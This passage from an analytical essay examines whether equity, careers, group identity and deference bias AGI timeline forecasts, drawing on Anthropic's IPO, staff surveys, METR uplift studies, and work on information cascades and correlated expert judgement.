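One of the Mechanize founders made the same defence, saying he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023 and had not planned to start an AI company until shortly before he did. He also thought the claim that money shapes Yudkowsky's views was very weak, and believed that people's social circles influence them far more. But another commenter pointed out that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. Holding a view early on, as Legg did, is good evidence that money did not create the view,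 but weaker evidence that money does not help sustain it.

Mechanize's founders could become billionaires if the company succeeds, while MIRI's staff own no shares that would gain value if people became more alarmed about AI. The argument is also mostly about whether AI is dangerous, rather than when AGI will arrive. A MIRI researcher could move their AGI forecast from 2030 to 2040 and still tell donors that AGI will kill everyone.

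### What urgency costs

A safety group that wrongly predicts an early date for AGI can lose credibility. This risk should discourage such predictions, but probably only weakly, because donors give now, while the embarrassment comes years later and falls on the whole field, including the groups that were more careful. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical piece, predicts a financial crash that may discredit talk of imminent AGI. It also predicts that funding for effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of AI safety, will survive the crash.

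Urgency can also help AI companies raise money, because an investor who comes to believe in short timelines but not in the danger has good reason to fund them. One researcher who had published on short timelines said that this had not happened in his experience. The venture capitalists he reached mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build on existing models, since few have enough money to invest in the largest AI companies, and he noticed no jump in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. He admitted that the people who contacted him were not a representative sample. Still, a group that wants AI slowed has to weigh this risk whenever it publicises a short timeline, unlike a company seeking investors.

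Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks safety advocates spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, they have known for at least two years that catastrophe is too likely and too close, and an international pause would be worth demanding whether AGI is three years away or eight. She thinks forecasts frighten newcomers without helping them decide what to do, and lead listeners to quibble over the numbers. She has also seen people drop promising projects that would peak in 2029 for faster but worse ones, as if work that continues past the median forecast date had no value.

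Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the date affects which American administration will make the important decisions and whether philanthropists should spend now or save. Another said that even a pause campaign has to decide how fast to use up its money and people. Still, Elmore's view fits poorly with the simplest version of Taylor's charge, because she runs an organisation that lives on donations and plays down the forecasts that are supposed to attract them. But she can be relaxed about the exact year only because she is confident that AGI is close. Her campaign would gain little if donors came to expect AGI in 2028 rather than 2032, but it would lose a great deal if they came to expect it in 2060.

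## Equity, careers and the forecasts of AI company staff

AI company staff have far more money at stake than anyone at a safety nonprofit. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees' stock options and share awards were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages $43.9 million across about 5,300 employees, or 73 times what MIRI paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2024.

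Most employees probably hold less than the average, because early employees got their shares when the company was worth much less. About 600 early employees have more than $100 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated from the company's October filing to go public that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. At $83 a share, each stake is worth about $20 billion, and the co-founders have promised to give most of that away.

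Staff usually receive equity as options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it gains value as the share price rises above that price. The $232.5 billion figure does not subtract what staff must pay to use their options. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later. Both vest, meaning they fully belong to the employee, only after the employee has worked at the company for an agreed time. Companies typically spread vesting over several years, so most employees would lose some unvested equity if they left. Each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price is worth about $530,000 to the average employee.

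### How shares could affect a forecast

Shareholders gain from deliberately misreporting their forecasts if it raises the share price. A chief executive can move the price, but an ordinary engineer can't and so gains almost nothing by exaggerating in an anonymous survey.

Owning shares could also change what people sincerely believe. In laboratory experiments, wanting an outcome had only small effects on probability estimates, but the participants stood to gain far less than $43.9 million.

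Employees' decisions about their own shares are some evidence of whether they believe their forecasts. One Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that many colleagues who had an early chance to sell shares spent the proceeds on exercising more options, which makes sense only if they expected the price to hold up or rise. The co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the public offering, as EconoTimes reported, but that was only about 1.4% of their combined stake at the offer price. People who privately thought the company was overhyped would want to sell more. However, the banks that run such offerings usually limit insiders' sales, and people can expect a share price to rise without expecting AGI.

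Career interests are more mixed. AI researchers earn more while the industry is booming, but AGI could put them out of work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030. That may not be welcome news for an employee who lives on a salary. Shares would probably gain value if it happened, offsetting some of the loss, so an employee who expects to be replaced has good reason to want them.

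### Why shares favour "safe" more than "soon"

Staff who own shares in their company have a stronger financial motive to believe that AI is safe than to believe that it is coming soon. They lose no money by believing in early AGI, but if they believe a new model is too dangerous to release and persuade their colleagues, the company loses sales and the share price falls, which could cost them a lot.

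Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, may reflect both pressures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly. This is one commentator's view of a document that lawyers wrote for investors, but a shareholder would want to send the message that powerful AI is coming soon and its dangers are manageable.

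A 2024 LessWrong post proposed that AI companies pay cash instead of shares to the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to release. According to the post, the companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, which gives these employees a conflict of interest because they could lose huge sums by raising an alarm.

One commenter favoured paying evaluators in cash but objected that a warning is more convincing from an evaluator who owns shares, because everyone can see that giving it costs them money. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who stands to lose as much as they do. Another reader worried about the expense, estimating that a mid-level researcher earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares of a thousand such people with cash would cost about $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risks, and Anthropic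 now has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

A trust has the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The company evidently thinks that owning shares could distort the judgement of the people who oversee it, but the staff who test its models can own shares.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to accept equity when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's character. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he wanted the money, partly to donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He planned to accept the shares for now, and to keep his finances healthy enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic or to have its shares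 lose value. He might give up the shares later if his role changed.

Another Anthropic employee thought their shares affected their judgement far less than their friends, colleagues and secure, high-status job did. They had pledged half their shares to charity, and couldn't remember ever thinking about the share price when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The experiments support the reader, since Babcock's mock litigants also thought they were immune. The pledge helps less than it might seem to because, as the employee admitted, donors still want the fortune they give away to be large.

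This debate was almost entirely about whether shareholders would underestimate danger, and nobody in it argued that Carlsmith's shares would make him expect AGI too early.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The best data on staff expectations come from Anthropic. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to its employees and to the American public, and it published the results ten days before filing for an IPO. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not anyone used it that way.

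| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,334 | 10,980 |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which counts against the idea that staff exaggerate everything about AI. It also counts slightly against the idea that staff expect more because they have seen unreleased systems, since people who had seen much better systems should also have rated today's AI more highly. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI, and the last row of the table fits that view. But motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern, because people have much more room to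 disagree about 2030 than about what a chatbot can do today.

The methods probably exaggerate the 52-point gap a little, but not by nearly enough to account for it. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would cut the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, but counting staff who skipped the question the same way would lower their 91% too. Only about a quarter of Anthropic's employees took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. When pollsters repeated the survey in September with 7,613 other Americans, the public figure rose to 44%.

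A Nobel-level discovery is also a narrower milestone than AGI. An AI could make one and still be unable to do most people's jobs, so the 91% is not a forecast of AGI by 2030.

The survey can't show whether shares influenced the answers, because it compared employees with people who differ from them in many other ways, including their reasons for choosing where to work. Comparing employees with each other would be more informative. If a company sets share awards in dollars, someone hired just before its valuation doubles gets twice as many shares as a colleague hired for the same job just after. If shares influence beliefs, the employee with more shares should expect AGI sooner. Anthropic could run this comparison with its own records, although the employees being compared would also differ slightly in how long they had worked there.

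### Reported and measured speed-ups

Employees' reports about their own productivity are easier to check than their forecasts. Forecasters call the factor by which AI speeds up software work "coding uplift", so at an uplift of 2x a programmer finishes twice as much in a day. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4x. That figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. (The geometric mean of 1x, 4x and 16x is 4x, whereas their ordinary average is 7x.)

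METR measured much smaller effects among programmers outside the AI companies. In an experiment that began in 2025, it randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for, and found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low because the programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part, since they would have had to do some of their work without it.

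The whole difference between 4x and 1.2x should not be attributed to shares, because the METR experiment started well before the April survey and AI improved quickly in between. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% in autumn 2025, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. That is slightly above METR's range for roughly the same period, and METR considered its own range too low. The staff already owned shares then, and their reports were not far from METR's range.

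A constant bias can't explain the rise that followed either. Staff estimates went from about 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the estimated gain (the part above 1x) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees had always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would have grown from 0.125 to 1.5, also twelvefold. For bias alone to produce the trend, it would have had to increase a great deal. That is possible, since their shares were gaining value over the same months.

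*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from company records. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and Anthropic produced more code per person. But more code does not necessarily mean more useful work, and this is also Anthropic's study of itself.

People without shares in AI companies also overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had no stake in an AI company that would explain the mistake, so some of the overestimate at Anthropic probably has a more ordinary cause, such as work feeling faster when it takes less effort. Correcting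 Anthropic's 4x for an error of the same proportion would give about 2.7x.

Outside forecasters use these reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated an uplift of 2x in mid-2026 after considering Anthropic's survey and METR's results. In his simplest method, he assumes that the gain above 1x doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The table shows the results of applying that method to each figure.

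| Starting uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Time to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR, low) | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 1.2x (METR, high) | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4x (Anthropic staff) | 2.7 | 13 months |

If the staff were wrong and the true figure was 1.2x, someone who trusted them would forecast the Automated Coder's arrival 20 months too early. That is a serious error for a company planning its next two years, but it explains little of the gap between forecasters who expect AGI before 2030 and those who expect it around 2050. A mistake about the doubling time would matter more, because all the times in the table would double if each doubling took ten months instead of five.

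### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had described millions of copies of such a system working 10 to 100 times faster than people, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jack Clark, a co-founder, said in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view.

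Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic never gave a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He thought meeting the forecast's date would require much faster progress than existing trends suggested. To make the forecast testable, he proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do both nearly all AI research without human help and most other remote office work.

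Redwood Research also published Greenblatt's sketch of what would have to happen along the way. Anthropic's research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. AI would do practically all research engineering by December. The staff's figure of 4x in April was ahead of this schedule, while Kokotajlo's 2x in mid-2026 was behind it.

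Progress has been quick since then, and AI has proved major open theorems, one of the abilities Amodei listed. But Anthropic does not seem to have automated its own research. Wilmers and colleagues reported in October that AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the main limit because people couldn't read everything the agents produced. The company was still hiring, though a smaller share of the jobs were junior technical ones. The forecast therefore looks likely to be wrong, though its deadline is not until July.

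If the prediction fails, that would be weaker evidence against Anthropic than it might appear. Greenblatt put the chance of failure at 94% and read Anthropic as putting it at 50%, so failure is less than twice as likely on his view as on Anthropic's. Success would be stronger evidence for Anthropic, because it is more than eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on his.

Shares also don't explain why Anthropic in particular chose such an early date. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind own shares too, but as far as Greenblatt knew, no other AI company had published an official AGI forecast. He also cautioned that many of Anthropic's employees may not share the official view. (How accurate company leaders' forecasts have been in general is a separate matter.)

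### Staff who gave up shares

If staff forecast early AGI only to protect their shares, those who give up their shares should stop. At least two have not.

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. At the time, OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatening to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI had dropped the threat by June, after journalists exposed it. That month, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

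Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, and those shares could also rise in value if investors came to expect AGI soon. Still, his public warning would be an odd way to raise their value, since it could just as easily lead to stricter laws.

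Both cases are good evidence that the men were sincere, and so against strategic reporting. They are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because a bias can outlast the motive that caused it. Both men also left because of how dangerous they think AI is, and only partly because of when they expect it to arrive. Two people who made headlines are not a fair sample either. Coxon's announcement drew 115 million views, and an employee who quietly leaves after deciding that AGI is 40 years away is unlikely to get that much attention.

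### How much an insider's forecast is worth

Bias makes an insider's forecast of early AGI weaker evidence, but outsiders can still learn a lot when insiders don't make one. In a hypothetical example, an outsider gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks an insider would say "soon" with 90% probability if it will arrive by then and 60% if it won't. Hearing "soon" should raise the outsider's estimate to about 39%, while an insider not saying it should lower the estimate to about 10%.

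Out of 100 such situations, AGI comes soon in 30, and insiders predict this in 27 of them. In the other 70 it doesn't come soon, but insiders still predict that it will in 42. They therefore make the prediction 69 times and are right 27 times, so hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to 39%. AGI comes soon in only three of the 31 situations where insiders don't predict it, so the absence of a prediction should lower the estimate to about 10%.

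Biased insiders' forecasts are more informative when they go against the bias. A forecast of early AGI from a shareholder in an AI company should barely change a reader's estimate of when AGI will arrive, but one that put AGI decades away would deserve close attention.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes a similar argument in a footnote. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could build an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen, so it must be some evidence that it will when some researchers do expect it. But the project says it gives such claims little weight, and notes that many other researchers have longer timelines.

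The logic is right, but the evidence may be even weaker than the footnote implies. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few of them would probably expect an early date whatever the truth was. If each of 1,000 researchers independently had a 1% chance of wrongly expecting an Automated Coder by 2029, at least one of them would almost certainly expect it. The proportion who expect it is more useful, and so is any change in that proportion. If Anthropic repeats its survey in 2027 and the proportion falls from 91% while its share price is still high, that fall will give outsiders a much better reason to revise their forecasts than the original 91% did.

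## Group identity and deference in the safety community

Safety researchers can have a lot to lose by changing their forecasts, even if they own no shares and could earn more elsewhere. Suppose someone at a safety organisation in Berkeley concludes that AGI won't arrive until 2070. Their work would seem much less urgent, and they would have to explain themselves to colleagues who chose their careers because they expected AGI soon. Those colleagues may also be most of their friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where funders and researchers cluster in a few buildings in a few cities, and where some researchers live with, date and socialise with nobody outside it. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, so the article criticises its own backer's circle.)

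Holding a wrong forecast does a researcher little harm compared with disagreeing with friends, since one person's opinion has almost no effect on when AGI arrives. Each person can therefore be better off agreeing with friends, even if this makes the whole group less accurate. Agreeing is riskier for people who plan their lives around the forecast. Someone who decides against having children because they expect AGI by 2030 will lose a great deal if it doesn't arrive by then.

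### What believers say about their own motives

People in the field have written about these motives but disagree about which way they bias people's judgment. A mathematician and computer scientist who had once considered working in AI safety wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that their skills already brought them money, fun and respect. The only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which a job preventing human extinction would provide, and they called this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning". They also noticed that phrases like "self-driving car" made them picture software as a person. They concluded that most of their belief in AI risk came from biases like these, and became much more sceptical.

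Noticing the bias wasn't enough for the writer to work out what to believe instead. They then suggested that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, about the chance of correctly guessing 166 coin tosses in a row. They admitted that the argument for this figure was rough, but nobody could be that sure about a young field of research.

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed his reasons for hesitating to believe that AGI was both fairly close and very dangerous, and sorted them by whether they ought to affect his beliefs. Several clearly shouldn't have, such as that he enjoyed being a contrarian and found it boring to agree that AI was the world's most important problem. He also wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely cause of their dying young. Finally, he liked being proved right, but wouldn't be alive to enjoy it if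 a prediction that AI would kill everyone came true.

Lifland thought other reasons for doubt might be justified: many smart people disagreed, the field had little idea what it was doing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been overconfident before about when technologies would arrive. Lifland also noticed that the story resembled those of some religions and cults, with paradise or destruction expected within a lifetime.

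Lifland belonged to the community that held the belief, but the motives he rejected were mostly pulling him away from it. He also noticed that he had a double standard. When an AI expert worried about AI, he found the conclusion suspiciously convenient, and when a novice did, he thought they didn't know enough to worry. A critic who can dismiss every short timeline by pointing to the forecaster's motives may be making the same mistake.

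Both accounts are mostly about whether AI is dangerous, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines. The people most attached to a belief are also the least likely to publish a list of their doubts about it.

### How many opinions twenty people have

Adopting a forecast because of who made it, without checking the argument, is usually called "deference". It can mislead a group even if its members want only the truth. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote an AGI date had worked it out themselves. Everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people, while everyone treated everyone else's date as separate evidence.

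Suppose two people start out thinking that AGI by 2035 is as likely as not. They read different evidence, and each arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A listener who started from the same place and trusts them both should multiply the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. But if one of them copied the other, the listener should only reach 80%. A listener who wrongly treats 80% estimates from three friends as independent will reach 98%.

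Most forecasts overlap without being exact copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of overlapping sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n people make forecasts whose errors all have the same variance, σ². Let r be the average correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

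m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Average correlation of errors (r) | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent people. Adding a 21st member to the group of 20 would raise the effective number from 1.9 by less than 0.01. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise it by 1.0, provided the listener gave the outsider's forecast about a third of the total weight.

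Nobody can yet measure how correlated the errors in AGI forecasts are, because nobody knows how wrong the forecasts are. In other fields, experts' judgements are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of that agreement may come from the experts being right, which isn't a problem. But in Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, experts who never speak to each other still agree closely if they rely on the same facts and give them similar weights. AI forecasters all see the same benchmark scores, so their errors would probably be correlated even if each worked alone.

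### An information cascade in three steps

In an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they take turns saying whether AGI will come "soon" or "late". They start from even odds, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

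1. Ann goes by her own evidence, which points to "soon", and says so.
2. Bob hears Ann. If his evidence also points to "soon", he agrees with her. If it points to "late", it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "soon".
3. Carol has now heard "soon" twice. Even if her own evidence points to "late", she should still think "soon" is about 57% likely, because Bob probably had evidence for it too. So she says "soon" whatever her own evidence is.

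Dan, who comes fourth, learns nothing from Carol's answer, because she would have given it whatever her own evidence showed. He is therefore in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people can end up agreeing based on what two people knew. In this example, the group settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, barely better than Ann would do alone. A hundred people who pooled their evidence would almost certainly get it right.

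Cascades are also fragile, because a little public news can reverse them. Carol was close to undecided, and so is anyone after her whose own evidence points to "late". The community's shift towards later dates during 2025 might look like such a reversal, but people who read the same disappointing news would also have moved together even without a cascade.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving probabilities instead of one-word answers. If Carol says "57%", Dan can tell that her own evidence pointed to "late", because otherwise she would have said 88%. But he can infer this only if he knows whom she had been listening to. Clarke therefore asked people who quote a date to say where they got it, even if their answer is that they don't know whom to trust.

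In laboratory versions of this game, people seem to copy too little. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* pooled 13 experiments and found that when participants would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned only 53% of what they could have. Other economists have replied that his method can find mistakes where there are none. The participants were also deciding whether to copy strangers, and a safety researcher may find it harder to ignore a friend whose judgement they admire.

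### Whom people say they copy

The best direct evidence on deference is a small survey reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023). In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the respondents themselves, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky came next. Anyone could answer, so the respondents were not a representative sample, and the survey didn't measure how much weight they gave each person.

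Some of those who named themselves were probably copying other people's views too. One respondent later suspected they had been "overly eager" to claim a view of their own, when they had confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts had heavily influenced this respondent, who thought they would give both less weight if seeing them for the first time. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that technical arguments don't necessarily prevent deference, because people can believe they are weighing an argument when they are trusting the person who makes it.

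Another commenter had followed one belief back to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told them that AI was about to reach a particular milestone, and hardly any could explain why, except that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis. The dozen opinions were worth little more than one. (It was a good one, because AI reached the milestone about a year later, though the commenter had forgotten what it was.)

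The arguments over METR's time-horizon results show that people feel strongly about timelines, but they are weaker evidence that people copy each other's views. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's 2025 paper plotted these lengths on a graph, and simply extending the trend implied that AI would become able to complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post, accused the forum of treating the graph as proof that AGI would arrive before 2030. One reader agreed that timelines had become one of the community's "dividing lines", and said that people who expect to die within two years find it hard to discuss them calmly.

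*How to game the METR plot* similarly complained that safety people were making huge changes to their timelines because of the graph. Progress in 2025 fell in the range of tasks taking one to four hours, and METR had just 14 tasks of that length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* went further and argued that experts accepted flawed research because it made a popular story look rigorous. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stood by the core results but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

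But people can overreact to the same graph without copying each other. The main target of the LessWrong post was *AI 2027*, which was nearly finished before METR published the graph. One of its authors said the graph had, if anything, moved his date for AGI slightly later. In 2026, the post's author added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

Some evidence also suggests that people in the safety community don't all copy one another's views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. But the interviews covered strategy in general, and people who disagree about strategy can still get their timelines from the same source.

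This is thin evidence for a claim about thousands of people. None of it compares people's forecasts before and after they hear someone else's, which a test of copying would require. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed a simple test in which people give a probability, see someone else's, and then give their own again.

### When copying is sensible

Most people don't have time to check the arguments about AGI, and copying a good forecaster will usually serve them better than their own guess. The people who repeated Hassabis's prediction in 2018 were right, even though they couldn't explain it. But a forecaster's record justifies copying them only on similar questions, and a correct prediction about the next year is limited evidence about a date decades away. Copying also adds no independent opinions, so a hundred people who copy Hassabis will be exactly as accurate as he is.

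Sceptics also copy each other and have reputations to protect. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A young computer scientist with such colleagues had good reason to keep quiet about expecting AGI soon. If colleagues took that silence to mean the scientist shared their doubts, they would have become more confident that AGI was far away without learning anything about AI.

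Safety researchers can also make the opposite mistake to deference, which a commenter on Clarke's post called "anti-deference". The commenter gave the example of people who hear Gary Marcus say that deep learning can't produce AGI and respond by expecting AGI even sooner. These people are still basing their forecasts on Marcus's opinion.

### Why copying can make dates later

Copying other people's timelines can make a person's own timeline later or earlier, depending on whom they copy. The respondent who had absorbed other people's dates remembered Cotra's as 2040 or 2050, and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away. By those dates, someone who copied Cotra in 2022 would have expected AGI at least a decade later than someone who copied Kokotajlo. Copying can explain why a group's dates are similar, but to explain why they are early, a critic has to show that the people being copied tend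 to give early dates.

Kokotajlo (2021) thinks that people in the safety community have made their timelines too long by deferring to one another. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he polled readers for two timeline forecasts, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considered everything else, including other people's views. The first set of forecasts was notably earlier. He called this weak evidence, and readers who answer his polls may already lean toward his view. He also thought that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept it to themselves, partly because it sounded crazy and partly because they feared that explaining their reasons would help someone build it.

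Kokotajlo was replying to someone who feared a cascade in the other direction. Kokotajlo had called 20 years a long timeline, and the other person objected that the most thorough study then available put the median about 35 years away. They worried that if people like Kokotajlo kept talking as though everyone expected AGI sooner, without publishing a solid case for it, others would start to expect it sooner merely because of such talk.

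## Incentives to forecast later dates

Some people benefit from forecasting AGI later than the evidence suggests, or from keeping an early forecast to themselves. Kokotajlo thought that many people who expected AGI soon kept quiet because they would sound crazy. This is one of several pressures, which affect different people. Some could change what a person believes. Those that change only what the person says would make public forecasts later than private ones.

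### Ridicule and the fear of another AI winter

Academics have a particular reason for caution, because AI has disappointed its backers before and lost funding as a result, which researchers call an "AI winter". Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, fell out of favour in the 1960s. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with 23 leading figures in AI, Geoffrey Hinton says that when he worked on them as a student in the 1970s, the consensus was that "they were just nonsense". Neural networks disappointed people again after the 1980s.

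A commenter on Taylor's essay said in 2019 that most AI researchers had long timelines and associated short ones with hype. The commenter said many worried about losing credibility and funding when the bubble burst, especially those who had lived through an AI winter. Universities can raise money without promising AGI. Hinton said Toronto's Vector Institute received a lot of money from government and industry for deep learning, which was already useful. An academic could therefore promote AI as valuable today and still call AGI distant, which helped with funding and respectability.

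Ford's book offers a rough test of whether this caution affected beliefs or only speech. He asked his interviewees for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The Verge (2018) reported that eighteen answered, with an average of 2099, and that only two let him publish their names. They were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. Ford suspected that people with early dates were "concerned about being held to it", but nearly everyone with a late date stayed anonymous too.

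Without Kurzweil's and Brooks's guesses, the remaining 16, all anonymous, put AGI at about 2097 on average. Only Ford knew who had said what, so these people had little ridicule to fear. A few gave much earlier dates, including 2036 and 2038, perhaps because they were anonymous, but fear of speaking publicly can't explain the late average. Years among sceptical colleagues could still have influenced what the respondents sincerely believed.

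### What Hinton and Hassabis said in 2018

In December 2018, VentureBeat ran interviews with Hinton and Hassabis under a headline saying that AGI was nowhere close to being a reality. Their own words were milder, and neither gave a date. Hassabis said there was "still much further to go", because AI systems couldn't efficiently apply what they had learned in one area to another. Hinton expected AI to take over more routine tasks but said "it's not going to replace you".

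The commenter on Taylor's essay cited this article, along with statements by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Brooks, as evidence that the field was not biased towards short timelines. LeCun said AGI was far away even though he was Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time.

By May 2023 Hassabis was saying that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). This is consistent with his 2018 remark that there was "much further to go", because he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, which was at least nine years away in 2018.

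Hinton's view changed more. Fortune (2026) recounts that he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he had previously believed that general AI was decades away. His departure suggests that working for a company can restrain what people say about danger. But by his own account he had believed in the later date, so he had not been hiding a short timeline.

Fear of ridicule is also a poor explanation for Hinton's earlier view, since he had spent decades on an approach that most of his colleagues dismissed. He didn't seem worried about another AI winter either. When Ford asked about one, Hinton replied that deep learning couldn't all be hype because it had already done great things.

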